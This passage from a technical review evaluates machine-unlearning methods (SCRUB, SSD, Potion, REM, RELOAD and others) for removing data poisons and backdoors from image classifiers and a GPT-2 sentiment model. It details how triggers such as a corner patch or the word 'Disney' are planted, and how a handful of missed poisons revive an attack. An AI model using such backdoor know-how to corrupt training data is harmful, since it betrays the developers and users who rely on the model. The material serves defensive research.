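Some algorithms were tuned more than others. EUk and CFk ran with three learning rates each. SCRUB ran with only one combination of loss weights, although Goel and colleagues had tried eight values of $\alpha$. NegGrad+ ran with $\beta$ fixed at 0.999. With 750 of the 50,000 images flagged, this gives each flagged image about one fifteenth of the weight of a retained one, so NegGrad+ pushed only weakly against the poisons. Some of the poor results for SCRUB and NegGrad+ may therefore come from their settings.

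### Witches' Brew and a sentiment attack

For Witches' Brew, Pawelczyk and colleagues altered 750 training images, 1.5% of the total. They tried the attack on 100 target images, and the poisoned model assigned the attacker's class to only about 30 of them. They could test unlearning only on those, so a single image changes the poison success rate by about three percentage points.

Fine-tuning, CFk and EUk mostly preserved test accuracy but did little or nothing to remove the attack. NegGrad+ also fell far short of removing it. Gradient ascent weakened the attack somewhat but lowered test accuracy by well over ten percentage points. The fine-tuning result conflicts with experiments in a later section, where fine-tuning removed Witches' Brew.

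The attack on GPT-2 adapts one that Wan and colleagues designed in 2023 for instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a language model learns to follow instructions. The trigger is the word "Disney", which appears in 355 of the training reviews. The attacker flips the sentiment labels of these reviews so the model learns to misjudge any review containing that word. The poison success rate is the share of the 58 test reviews mentioning Disney to which the model assigns the attacker's label.

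To save compute, Pawelczyk and colleagues cut every review to 128 tokens (word fragments). They note that a limit of 256 or 512 would have made the attack much stronger, probably because many reviews mention Disney only later. They therefore tested the algorithms against a weaker attack, which fine-tuning and CFk still barely reduced.

EUk did far worse. After 0.6, 0.8 and 1 epoch, the model scored 0% on ordinary reviews and gave the attacker's answer on all the targeted ones. Guessing between two sentiments would score about 50%, so the reset layers had apparently not relearned the task. On ResNet-18, the same algorithm kept test accuracy at about 89%, so a developer cannot assume that an algorithm harmless on one model will be harmless on another.

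### Indiscriminate poisoning

With indiscriminate poisons, test accuracy shows how much of the damage an algorithm has repaired. Pawelczyk and colleagues put no limit on how far the attacker could change the pixels. They acknowledge that this may be unrealistic, but it gave them poisons strong enough to test unlearning on. These are the results with 750 poisons, after ten epochs of unlearning:

| Model | Test accuracy | Share of lost accuracy regained |
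|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no unlearning | 81.67% | – |
| Retraining | 89.24% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 87.71% | 80% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 50% |
| Gradient ascent | about 10% | none |

In Pawelczyk and colleagues' results for this attack, the model lost 7.57 percentage points to the poisons, and SCRUB regained 3.81 of them. SCRUB did less well than fine-tuning, which is simpler, but it clearly improved the model. The results don't support the statement in their text that SCRUB "completely fails" against the attack.

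Gradient ascent reduced the model's accuracy to 10%, which is chance with ten classes. The design of the attack may explain this. The attacker makes poisons whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at a bad set of weights. With 750 poisons and 49,250 clean images, the average poison gradient must be about 66 times as large as the average clean one. If training settles near those weights, ascent on the poisons takes very large steps, and the algorithm never trains on the retained set to repair the damage. A second algorithm also fell to 10%, but the paper identifies it as noisy gradient descent in the table's heading and as NegGrad+ in the caption. NegGrad+ seems more likely, because it also raises the loss on the poisons.

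CFk and EUk made the model less accurate than it was before unlearning. Both leave the early layers as they were after the attack. Fine-tuning differs from CFk only in that it also updates those layers, so part of the damage is probably there.

### The Gaussian test

With Gaussian poisons there is no attack to stop, only a trace of the noise to find. Pawelczyk and colleagues look for it in six steps:

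1. Pick some training images at random. Add separate random noise $\xi$ to each, with variance $\varepsilon^2$, and keep a record of it.
2. Train the model on the dataset with the noisy versions in place of the originals.
3. Run the unlearning algorithm with all the noisy images as the flagged set.
4. For each original image without noise, compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the pixels. It shows which small changes to the image would raise the loss fastest.
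5. Compute how well this gradient lines up with the recorded noise:

$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi\rangle}{\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

6. Compare these scores with the scores for fresh noise that the model has never seen.

If the model has no trace of the noise, $g$ and $\xi$ are independent, and the scores follow a standard normal distribution regardless of the model's other properties. If the model trained on the noisy image, its loss is low at $x+\xi$. Moving from the original image $x$ towards the noisy one therefore tends to lower the loss, which shifts the scores below zero.

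In one experiment with 750 poisons, noisy gradient descent moved the average score from −0.346 to −0.234, removing only about a third of the shift from zero. Chance cannot explain the remaining shift, because the average of 750 independent standard normal scores would have a standard error of about 0.037, which puts −0.234 more than six standard errors below zero.

Most of the results use a different measure. Suppose an auditor sets a threshold that only 1% of the scores for fresh noise pass, and calls every image whose score passes it a training example. If the average score has shifted by $\mu$, the auditor identifies this share of the poisons:

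$$1-\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(0.99)-|\mu|\bigr)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With no shift the share is 1%, the same as for fresh noise, so 1% is a perfect result. A shift of 0.346 gives about 2.4%, and a shift of 0.234 gives about 1.8%.

The results for ResNet-18 with 750 poisons were:

| Algorithm | Test accuracy | Poisons identified at 1% false alarms |
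|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 2.8% |
| Retraining | 89.9% | 1% (expected) |
| Fine-tuning | 90.2% | 2.8% |
| CFk | 90.2% | 2.7% |
| EUk | 88.8% | 2.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 85.0% | 2.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 62.1% | 1.8% |
| Noisy gradient descent | 87.3% | 1.5% |

The smaller differences in the last column mean little, since 2.8% of 750 images is 21 and 2.4% is 18. Fine-tuning left the trace unchanged. Noisy gradient descent removed most of it and lowered accuracy by less than three points, while gradient ascent removed somewhat less and lowered accuracy by almost 28 points. The pattern was the same with 1,000 and 1,250 poisons.

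A standard membership inference test would have missed these traces. Such tests are used to determine whether a given example was in the training data, and the simplest version classifies an example as training data if the model's loss on it is low. But a good model also has a low loss on most images it has never seen. When Pawelczyk and colleagues applied this version to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it did no better than chance at low false-alarm rates, even before unlearning, so failing to detect the flagged examples afterward would not show that an algorithm had removed them.

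The Gaussian test avoids this problem because the model can only have learned a particular noise pattern from the image that contained it. The auditor also knows exactly how the scores should be distributed if no trace of the noise remains. Stronger membership tests estimate this distribution by training hundreds of comparison models, whereas the Gaussian test needs only one training run.

The ranking changed on GPT-2, where the noise is added to the numerical representations of the words. The auditor accepts 10% false alarms here, so after perfect unlearning it would identify 10% of the poisons. With 2.5% of the training data poisoned, it identified 14.3% before unlearning. Fine-tuning and NegGrad+ left this slightly higher, at 14.4% and 14.6%. SCRUB lowered it to 13% and noisy gradient descent to 11%, but their test accuracy fell to about 82% and 81%, against 88.5% for retraining. Pawelczyk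 and colleagues write that SCRUB fares well on this task, which is generous, because it removed less than a third of the excess over 10% and its accuracy was almost seven points below that of retraining.

SSD failed the Gaussian test on both models. On ResNet-18, Pawelczyk and colleagues increased the number of weights it shrank until the model became less accurate, but a detectable trace remained. However, it is unclear which settings they tried. Their plot shows selection thresholds between 0 and 0.1, while Foster and colleagues mostly used 10. Pawelczyk and colleagues also write that larger thresholds shrink more weights, but in SSD's formula they shrink fewer.

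Earlier experiments had found SSD at least partly effective against triggers, and Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute their different result to their attacks being more adversarial. But random noise is hardly more adversarial than a trigger. A likelier reason is that each Gaussian poison has its own noise. A patch that appears in every poison can produce the specialised weights that SSD shrinks, but 750 unrelated noise patterns share no feature for a weight to specialise in.

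The Gaussian test is also too strict for a developer who only wants to stop an attack, because it detects any influence, even if harmless. Fine-tuning left the whole trace in ResNet-18, yet the model classified ordinary images as accurately as a retrained one.

### Flipped labels and visible patches

Algorithms do better against some simpler attacks. In *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks*, Hoang, Rana and colleagues (2023) tested an algorithm called Projected-Gradient Unlearning (PGU) on mislabelled images. Like gradient ascent, PGU lowers the probability of the flagged labels. But before each step, it removes the part of the update that lies in the directions most important to the retained set. It computes these directions from summaries stored after training, so the developer no longer needs the retained images. When the flagged images are poisons, PGU also rewards the model for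 being confident in some other class.

Hoang and colleagues swapped labels between pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, such as cats and dogs, and gave PGU all the mislabelled images. Test accuracy changed as follows:

| Mislabelled images | Poisoned model | After PGU | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 86.07% | 87.95% | 89.81% |
| 10,000 | 79.32% | 86.87% | 88.89% |
| 15,000 | 69.69% | 85.46% | 88.69% |
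| 20,000 | 56.78% | 85.13% | 87.68% |
| 25,000 | 45.36% | 83.12% | 86.86% |

On a small five-layer network, PGU regained half of the lost accuracy when 5,000 images were mislabelled and about nine tenths when 25,000 were. Its accuracy was always lower than that of retraining, by about 1.9 to 3.7 percentage points.

*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) provides a broader comparison, using a software framework with 23 unlearning methods, including retraining, SCRUB, SSD, BadT and PGU. Here too, the developer knows every poison. The test model was a ResNet-18 that reached 93.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained on clean data.

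For the backdoor attack, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei put a 4×4 patch in the corner of 5,000 training images and labelled them all as class 0, airplanes. Retraining left a poison success rate of about 10%. A correct model cannot score lower, because a tenth of the test images are airplanes. Most methods, including SCRUB, SSD and BadT, reduced the rate to a low level and kept accuracy high.

Five methods failed. One of them, L-CODEC, made the model assign everything to class 0, giving 10% accuracy and a poison success rate of almost 100%. The other four were entries to a 2023 unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. One of these, FCS, preserved accuracy but left a poison success rate of 35%. All four end by training on the retained set, which contains no patches, so this last stage provides no training signal to change the model's response to one. This is consistent with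 the weak results for fine-tuning on Witches' Brew and the Disney attack. A method called $\ell_1$-sparsity also trains only on the retained set, but it did remove the backdoor. It first deletes many of the network's weights, which may have destroyed the patch detector or made it easier to overwrite.

For label flipping, the poisons were 2,500 or 5,000 images with labels swapped within five pairs of classes. The results were more mixed:

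- With 2,500 flipped labels, SCRUB was among the most effective methods. So were two of the competition entries that had failed against the backdoor.
- PGU and $\ell_1$-sparsity restored test accuracy at 2,500, but the models still gave many of the flagged images their false labels.
- SSD made the model forget the false labels but also made it less accurate.
- With 5,000 flipped labels, PGU no longer preserved accuracy, while $\ell_1$-sparsity had the best balance of all.

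These verdicts depend on an unusual measure. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei measure the attack's success rate by counting the flagged training images that still receive their false labels. By this measure, an attack can succeed while doing little harm to the model's users, because a model can mislabel one particular training image of a cat and still classify new cats correctly.

SSD's results fit the way it works. It removed the effect of a patch that all the poisons shared, but it damaged the model when the poisons were ordinary images with swapped labels. The weights that matter for a mislabelled cat image are mostly the ones the model uses to recognise cats in general. SSD is also sensitive to its settings, which may have contributed to its results because the study generally used the settings from each method's original paper.

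Like Pawelczyk and colleagues, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei concluded that success depends heavily on the attack. The two studies differ on SCRUB, which did well against patches and flipped labels but repaired only half the damage from indiscriminate poisoning. The difference between the attacks is probably the main reason. Poisons with a patch or a wrong label have an obvious feature for the model to unlearn, whereas indiscriminate poisoning relies on pixel changes optimised to steer training.

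### Two explanations of the failures

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two reasons why unlearning can fail even with a perfect flagged set. The first is that poisons move the model's weights further than the same number of clean examples would, so an algorithm has more to undo, and a tenth of the training compute may not be enough.

They tested this with logistic regression, which amounts to a single-layer network. A ResNet-18 trained on clean data converted each CIFAR-10 image into 4,096 numbers, and the regression learned to classify the images from those. Removing 384 poisons moved the regression's weights much farther than removing 384 random clean images.

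In logistic regression, this distance is a reasonable guide to how much work remains, because the loss has no separate local minima where training could end up. Deep networks can have very different weights and still behave alike, so the distance between two of them is a poor guide. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei used SSD and PGU to remove 1,000 clean images from one class. The two resulting models were equally far from the retrained model, but test accuracy was 82% for SSD and 91% for PGU.

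If distance is the main obstacle, more training should help. More training with noisy gradient descent reduced the share of Gaussian poisons that the auditor could identify from 2% after six epochs to 1.7% after eight and 1.5% after ten. With EUk, the share stayed at about 2.5% throughout.

The other explanation is that poisons move the weights in a direction at right angles to those in which clean examples move them. If so, an algorithm would have to use gradients from the poisons themselves. Pawelczyk and colleagues based this explanation on a linear regression with 10,000 artificial examples, each with 1,000 input values, to which they added 1,000 indiscriminate poisons. The cosine of the angle between the steps on clean data and the direction towards the retrained model was close to zero. They also had to remove 3,200 clean examples to shift the model as far as the 1,000 poisons did,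 which supports the distance explanation as well.

A linear regression is simple enough to work out what a right angle means. With squared loss, the gradient on the clean data is

$$\nabla L_R(\theta) = \Sigma\,(\theta - \theta_R)$$

where $\theta_R$ is the retrained model and $\Sigma$ describes how much the inputs vary. Each training step therefore corrects an error in a weight in proportion to the variance of its input. In this experiment, 50 of the inputs had a variance of 1 and the other 950 had a variance of 0.0001. The near-zero cosine suggests that the poisons mainly changed weights of the second kind, which clean data corrects 10,000 times more slowly. But it does correct them, and with enough steps fine-tuning would reach $\theta_R$. The experiment thus shows that fine-tuning can be extremely slow, rather than that it can never work.

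The results on deep networks fit this explanation only in part. Fine-tuning on ResNet-18 regained 80% of the accuracy lost to indiscriminate poisoning, the same attack used in the regression. SCRUB and gradient ascent, which unlike fine-tuning use the poisons, did worse. For flipped labels, Hoang and colleagues argue that unlearning a wrong label is closely related to learning from the correctly labelled images, which is nearly the opposite of assuming a right angle. They relaxed PGU's projection in the last layer because strict right angles would have hindered the correction. The direction explanation is more plausible for a patch, which clean images never contain.

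### What a perfect flagged set can test

When an algorithm fails with a perfect flagged set, the cause must be the algorithm, its settings or its compute budget, so a better detector would not have helped. On this basis, Pawelczyk and colleagues concluded that approximate unlearning currently offers limited benefit over retraining.

Success is harder to interpret, because these experiments contain no detection errors. Retraining and fine-tuning never train on a missed poison, and SCRUB, SSD and the other algorithms that try to undo the effect of the flagged images never do this to a correctly labelled clean image. The results therefore do not show how much worse the algorithms would perform with a real detector.

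## Experiments with only some poisons flagged

Goel and colleagues designed their 2024 experiments around a developer who inspects only a random part of the training data. If the developer inspects a tenth of it, the flagged set has perfect precision but only about 10% recall. The researchers flagged between 10% and 100% of the poisons, chosen at random.

### The corrective unlearning experiments

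The first attack was a BadNets backdoor. Goel and colleagues turned about three pixels in the bottom right corner of an image white and changed its label to class 0. They did this to 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and to 500 in CIFAR-100. For the second attack, interclass confusion, they mislabelled 5,000 images of cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and 500 images of maples and oaks in CIFAR-100. They compared retraining, CF, SCRUB, BadT and SSD.

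Against the backdoor, retraining did not improve corrected accuracy at all while fewer than 80% of the poisons were in the flagged set. CF and SCRUB also did badly, though SCRUB was the better of the two. SSD restored the correct answers on triggered images with only 10% of the poisons, or 50 images. It was also the only algorithm that made the model noticeably worse on ordinary images:

| Algorithm | Removes the backdoor with 10% flagged? | Accuracy change, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy change, CIFAR-100 |
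|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | No | +0.75 | +0.23 |
| CF | No | +0.97 | +0.40 |
| SCRUB | No | +0.69 | +0.09 |
| BadT | No | +0.29 | +0.02 |
| SSD | Yes | −8.94 | −3.25 |

The changes are in percentage points, averaged over all the flagged shares. The poisoned models started at 90.52% on CIFAR-10 and 73.79% on CIFAR-100.

For interclass confusion, by contrast, retraining improved steadily as the flagged share grew, and CF did better than SCRUB. SSD did not reduce the confusion at any of its settings, yet it lowered accuracy by 1.63 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.43 on CIFAR-100. BadT did poorly against both attacks because random outputs on the flagged images do not help the model find the right class. With 80% or less of the poisons flagged, no algorithm worked well against both attacks.

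When Goel and colleagues mislabelled fewer images, the models no longer showed the confusion on test images but still gave wrong answers on the mislabelled training images. A developer who checks only new images could therefore miss these errors.

### How missed poisons bring the attack back

A recall of 80% leaves 100 of the 500 poisons in the retained set. Goel and colleagues also ran the backdoor attack with only 100 poisons in total, and it still worked. A developer who flags 400 of 500 poisons and retrains is therefore repeating that smaller attack. This suggests that the number of missed poisons matters more than their share of the total. With 1,000 poisons, the developer would have to flag 90% to leave the same 100.

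So few poisons are enough because nothing in the clean data contradicts them. If a share $q$ of the retained set consists of missed poisons, the loss that retraining minimises is

$$L_R = (1-q)\,L_{\text{clean}} + q\,L_{\text{missed}}$$

Clean images don't contain the patch, so $L_{\text{clean}}$ doesn't depend on how the model responds to it. The missed poisons all pair the patch with the attacker's label. Lowering $q$ makes learning the trigger reduce the loss by less, but it adds no penalty for learning it.

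Mislabelled cats, by contrast, compete with correctly labelled ones. Half of the 5,000 cats in the CIFAR-10 training set carry the label "dog". If the developer flags a share $a$ of these mislabelled cats, the share of the remaining cats with the wrong label is $(1-a)/(2-a)$. This is a half with none flagged, a third with half flagged, and a sixth with 80% flagged. Each additional flagged image slightly lowers the share of wrong labels, which fits the steady improvement of retraining in this test.

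Another disadvantage of fine-tuning is that it starts from a model that already fits the missed poisons. If the trigger's effect begins to weaken, the loss on those images rises, and the next training steps restore the effect.

SCRUB protects the backdoor on the missed poisons. Its repair steps train the model to match the poisoned model's outputs and the dataset's labels, and for a missed poison the attacker chose both. BadT also copies the poisoned model's outputs on retained images. In *Potion*, Schoepf and colleagues attribute the failure of such methods to this strict protection of everything the developer has not flagged.

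### Why SSD needs only a few of the poisons

SSD does no training, so missed poisons can affect it only through the importance values. Suppose a weight matters only to images with the patch, and has an average importance of $c$ on them. If poisons make up a share $\pi$ of the data, then

$$\frac{I_{F,i}}{I_{D,i}} \approx \frac{c}{\pi c} = \frac{1}{\pi}$$

The flagged share does not appear in this ratio, so a smaller flagged set makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

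SSD can work only if such specialised weights exist. Goel and colleagues looked for them by computing how many times more each weight mattered to the flagged set than to the retained set. A few weights stood out for the backdoor, with ratios of around 800, but no ratio reached 200 for interclass confusion. They concluded that a few weights link the patch to the false label, while the confusion of cats and dogs is spread over many weights that the model also needs for other things.

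Missed poisons raise a weight's importance for the retained set, and the confusion test on CIFAR-10 had ten times as many poisons, so the difference in number could explain part of the gap. But it cannot explain why SSD also failed on CIFAR-100, where both attacks used 500 images.

When SSD worked, the repaired model also classified the poisoned training images correctly. A developer could therefore use it to relabel the flagged images.

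### The exception with two classes

Goel and colleagues also tested the backdoor on PCam, a two-class dataset of lymph node scans in which the model has to decide whether a scan shows metastatic tissue. Retraining, CF and BadT again did poorly until the developer had flagged most of the poisons. SSD again did well when few were flagged, and this time SCRUB did too.

Goel and colleagues had expected this, because with two classes, moving away from the attacker's label means moving towards the right one.

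This explains where the predictions go, but not why they stay there. For the last 800 of its 1,000 steps, SCRUB trained only on a retained set that still contained missed poisons. On CIFAR-10, that kind of training preserves the trigger's effect. It is unclear why it did not do so on PCam.

### Potion: choosing settings with an incomplete flagged set

SSD's result on the backdoor depended heavily on its settings. Only a few of the settings that best preserved accuracy also removed the attack. One reason the settings are hard to choose is that the right threshold depends on the ratio $1/\pi$, and therefore on the total number of poisons, which the developer does not know. This ratio is about 50 if 2% of the data is poisoned and about 500 if 0.2% is.

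Schoepf and colleagues argued in *Potion* that the method Goel and colleagues used to choose settings itself damaged the models, because half of the score rewarded changing the predicted class of flagged images. About a tenth of the poisoned images in CIFAR-10 really are airplanes (class 0), so the attacker's label is correct for them. The model must misclassify these airplanes to get the maximum score.

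With equal weights, a setting that loses nine points of ordinary accuracy but changes the last tenth of the predictions scores higher than one that keeps the accuracy and leaves those predictions unchanged. SSD's average loss on CIFAR-10 was close to nine points, at 8.94. On CIFAR-100, where only about 1% of the poisons belong to class 0, the loss was 3.25 points, which is smaller, as expected, but still too large for this explanation to account for alone.

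Accuracy on the retained set is also a poor guide to whether unlearning worked, because that set still contains the missed poisons with their false labels. When the model forgets the trigger, it starts to assign these poisons their true classes. These correct predictions count as errors, so measured accuracy falls.

Schoepf and colleagues therefore used only the flagged poisons to decide when to stop. Their procedure, Poison Trigger Neutralisation (PTN), works as follows:

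1. Compute the importance of every weight for the flagged set and for the whole dataset. This is the expensive part, and the developer does it once.
2. Choose a threshold so high that only a few weights exceed it.
3. Shrink those weights, then measure how many flagged images still get the attacker's label.
4. If this share is above 20% of its original value, lower the threshold a little and repeat. Otherwise stop.

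The 20% stopping point allows for the airplanes among the flagged CIFAR-10 images, which a repaired model should still assign to class 0. Stopping points below 10% made the search damage the model, while those of 50% or more ended it before the trigger was gone. PTN relies on the observation that, as the threshold falls, the attack collapses before ordinary accuracy is seriously damaged. It also assumes that the flagged images are poisons, and false positives violate that assumption.

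The second change concerns how to measure importance. If SSD's estimate of a weight's importance for all the data comes out at a tenth of its proper value, the ratio is ten times too high, and SSD may shrink a weight that the model needs. Schoepf and colleagues wanted a measure that produces fewer values close to zero. They started from an existing one, called loss-free or LF, which needs no labels:

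$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\,\lVert f(x_k;\theta)\rVert^{w}}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

Here $f(x_k;\theta)$ is the vector of the network's outputs for image $x_k$, and the double bars denote its length. LF uses $w=2$, while the new measure, XLF, uses $w=1$. For a length $n$, the derivative of $n^2$ is $2n$ times the derivative of $n$, so squaring gives more weight to images with large outputs and spreads the importance values further apart.

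Schoepf and colleagues tested these changes on the CIFAR backdoor experiments with 100, 500 and 1,000 poisons, at each of the ten flagged shares. They also tested the case where the developer has flagged only one poison. "Healed" below means corrected accuracy as a percentage of that of a model retrained without any poisons.

| Method | Healed, 10–100% flagged | Accuracy change | Healed, one poison flagged | Accuracy change |
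|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLF with PTN | 93.72% | −1.41 | 68.01% | −1.34 |
| LF with PTN | 92.49% | −2.62 | 60.60% | −5.94 |
| SSD with PTN | 87.52% | −3.76 | 18.24% | 0.00 |
| SSD with the earlier search | 83.41% | −5.68 | 18.24% | 0.00 |
| Retraining | 40.68% | +0.04 | 19.49% | +0.11 |
| Poisoned model | 18.24% | – | 18.24% | – |

The poisoned model already classifies 18.24% of triggered images correctly. From that baseline, retraining closed only about 27% of the gap to a clean model, compared with 80% for SSD and 92% for XLF with PTN.

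In the intermediate rows, adding PTN to SSD raised healing by about 4 points, and replacing SSD's importance measure with LF raised it by another 5. XLF raised it by only a little over 1 point more, but it nearly halved the remaining loss of accuracy.

XLF's result hardly depended on recall. With every poison flagged, it healed 94.50%, less than a percentage point above its average over all the shares. Retraining healed 99.99% in that case, so it is still the better choice for a developer who is confident they have found every poison and has enough compute. On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, XLF with PTN took 11 seconds and retraining took 141.

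When only one poison is flagged, PTN measures accuracy on a single image, so the result is either 0% or 100%. The search therefore stops at the first threshold that changes the image's class, whether or not the trigger is gone. This may be why coarser steps, which tend to overshoot, worked better. Increasing the search variable by 1% at a time healed 50.07%, increasing it by 10% healed 68.01%, and doubling it healed 80.64%.

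Schoepf and colleagues then used the same settings on a vision transformer, a different type of image network, and with other triggers. On Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, XLF healed 97.28% with the usual patch and 97.67% with a patch in a randomly chosen corner. It healed only 80.78% when the trigger was a faint sine wave over the whole image. They suggest that a pattern mixed into the entire image is harder to separate from what the model needs than a patch is.

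XLF's advantage was smaller on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. With the patch, XLF healed 70.83% and retraining healed 39.80%, but with the sine wave the figures were 68.00% and 65.11%. The sine-wave attack had only partly worked, since the poisoned model already scored 43.93%. When the patch moved between corners, no method could remove the attack using only one flagged example.

### Poisons that share no pattern

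The *Potion* experiments left out mislabelled images without a trigger, on the grounds that such images have no common feature to unlearn. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) tested Potion on such images in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*. They describe each attack by its regularity, meaning how much the corrupted examples have in common. Backdoors have high regularity, interclass confusion has medium regularity, and randomly chosen images with random wrong labels have the least.

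Retraining with an incomplete flagged set works worst against attacks with high regularity. The model learns a rule from a few missed images with a patch and applies it to every image with the patch, whereas it mostly learns just the one label from a missed image with a random wrong label.

The opposite is true of SSD and Potion. PTN keeps lowering its threshold until the model stops giving the flagged images their false labels. Random mislabelling leaves no small group of specialised weights, so PTN has to damage much of the network to reach that point.

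Schoepf and colleagues ran all three attacks on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted images, flagging the same ten shares of them. They count a corrupted training image as healed if the model assigns it to its true class, so their numbers are not comparable with those from *Potion*. The averages below are for a half-size ResNet-9.

| Algorithm | Healed | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.16% | 90.54% |
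| Gradient ascent | 63.98% | 86.97% |
| Retraining | 53.61% | 90.46% |
| Potion | 49.39% | 53.06% |
| SCRUB | 47.09% | 90.71% |
| BadT | 46.17% | 90.23% |
| No unlearning | 35.33% | 89.94% |

Potion's test accuracy of 53.06% is an average that includes the backdoor attack, where it works well. Gradient ascent came second to REM in this comparison, although Goel and colleagues had not thought it worth including. Gradient ascent does not use the retained set, so missed poisons cannot bring the attack back. But its score is also an average, and it does much worse on attacks with lower regularity.

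REM accepts that training on the retained set will teach the model the missed poisons again, and tries to control where in the network this happens. It has four steps:

1. Add new neurons with random weights to the layers of the poisoned network.
2. Push the original part of the network away from the false labels of the flagged images, without using the retained set, until accuracy on those labels is below 20%. This step uses negative preference optimisation (NPO), a relative of gradient ascent that compares the loss with that of the starting model to avoid ruining the network.
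3. Train the enlarged network on all the data, including the flagged images with their false labels. Every image passes through the whole original part, but through only a fifth of the new neurons. That fifth is random for each unflagged image and the same for all flagged ones. Meanwhile, NPO continues to push the original part away from the false labels.
4. Delete the new neurons.

In the third step, the network can fit the false labels most easily through the new neurons that the flagged images share, because training discourages the original part from learning those labels. Each missed poison uses a random fifth of the new neurons, which on average includes a fifth of the shared ones. Some of what the network learns about the trigger from missed poisons can therefore also end up in the shared neurons, and step four deletes it.

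In a backdoor test with half the poisons flagged, the original part of the network assigned the attacker's label to 99.0% of the poisoned images before unlearning. After five epochs, that share had fallen to about 10%, while the network with its added neurons still learned the attack.

This redirection had a smaller effect in Schoepf and colleagues' ablation than their description of it as essential suggests. When they replaced it with ordinary fine-tuning on the retained set and kept pushing against the flagged images, the share healed fell only from 81.16% to 77.31%. NPO alone healed 64.84%, so most of the gain over NPO came from repairing the model while still pushing against the known poisons. The version of SCRUB that Goel and colleagues tested stops pushing after a fifth of its steps.

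REM's performance also depends on how much a network has memorised. With a full-size ResNet-9, it healed 65.35%, still well ahead of gradient ascent at 51.98%. On a vision transformer trained to read house numbers, the gap was narrower, 84.67% against 80.28%. On Imagenette with only 100 corrupted images, REM healed 76.03%, SCRUB 67.63% and retraining 65.93%. Schoepf and colleagues attribute the smaller differences there to the low number of poisons, which leaves fewer in the retained set to teach the network the attack again.

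For random mislabelling, a developer can get part of the benefit of unlearning without finding any poisons. Example-tied dropout, a training method by Maini and colleagues, gives each training image its own small set of neurons, which tend to store what the model memorises about that image. The method switches all of these neurons off after training. With no poisons flagged, models trained this way assigned 56.97% of the corrupted images to their true class, more than retraining achieved on average. The method does nothing against a backdoor, because the network stores a pattern shared by many images in the neurons that all images use.

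### RELOAD

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced RELOAD, an algorithm that also starts with a form of gradient ascent. RELOAD is meant for privacy cases, where a company may want to delete someone's data immediately and have the model unlearn it later. If the company stored the gradient of the summed loss over the whole dataset at the end of training, it can subtract the gradient over the retained set to get the gradient over the deleted examples.

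RELOAD takes one ascent step along this gradient. It then gives each weight $k$ a "knowledge value",

$$\frac{|\nabla_k \mathcal{L}_F| + \epsilon}{|\nabla_k \mathcal{L}_D| + \epsilon}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the summed loss and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. It resets the weights with the lowest values to new starting values, and finally fine-tunes the model on the retained set until training converges. In a privacy test on CIFAR-10, this took about a quarter as long as retraining.

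Newatia and colleagues also tried RELOAD on the CIFAR-10 backdoor with 100 poisons. It reached high corrected accuracy at every flagged share from 10% (ten poisons) upwards, while the other algorithms often did poorly at low shares. On CIFAR-100, BadT did better than RELOAD but needed much more computation. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Goel and colleagues, in which BadT was among the weakest algorithms.

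It is also unclear why RELOAD works. The knowledge value is meant to be low for weights that are well adjusted to the flagged examples, since the loss on those examples then has a gradient close to zero. But the gradient is also zero for weights that have no effect on the flagged examples, so RELOAD may reset many weights unrelated to the poison. SSD selects nearly the opposite weights, those to which the flagged examples are unusually sensitive.

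The last stage is harder to explain, because with ten poisons flagged, RELOAD fine-tunes to convergence on a retained set that contains the other 90. Perhaps 90 poisons are too few to reteach the trigger in a short round of fine-tuning, even though 100 were enough during full training. If so, RELOAD would do worse against an attack with 500 or 1,000 poisons.

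## Experiments with falsely flagged clean examples

In all the experiments so far, the flagged set contained only poisons. Li and colleagues instead gave the algorithms the output of real detectors, which in most cases flagged far more clean images than poisons. Their own detector, Δ-Influence, starts from one test image that the model misclassifies and searches the training data for the examples responsible.

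### Tracing one error back to the training data

Suppose a driver reports that the traffic-sign classifier reads a stop sign with a yellow patch as a speed-limit sign. An influence function estimates how much each training example contributed to that answer. Let $z_{te}$ be the test image together with the label the model gave it, and $z_i$ a training example with its own label. The influence is

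$$\mathrm{Infl}(z_i, z_{te}) = \nabla L(z_{te})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i)$$

where $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on one example and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The score is positive if training on $z_i$ makes the model more confident of the label it gave the test image. (Li and colleagues print the formula with a minus sign, which measures the effect on the loss instead, but their description of the results fits the version without it.) The Hessian of a network with millions of weights is too large to compute, so they use an approximation called EK-FAC.

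Flagging the examples with the highest influence produces many false positives. One likely reason is that photographs of real speed-limit signs also make the model more confident of the answer "speed limit". Li and colleagues therefore measure how the influence changes when they alter the test image. Each alteration gives the image a random label and blurs, rotates, flips or recolours it. If the label of the patched stop sign becomes "yield", the poisons that trained the model to answer "speed limit" now make it less confident of the label, so their influence drops sharply. The influence of most clean images changes less, and in no consistent direction.

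A single alteration can also lower the influence of some clean images by a lot. Δ-Influence therefore uses $n$ alterations $g_1, \dots, g_n$ and flags an example only if its influence drops far enough under nearly all of them:

$$\#\bigl\{j : \mathrm{Infl}(z_i, g_j(z_{te})) - \mathrm{Infl}(z_i, z_{te}) < \tau\bigr\} > n - n_{tol}$$

Here $\tau$ is the threshold for a large drop, and $n_{tol}$ controls how many exceptions the rule allows.

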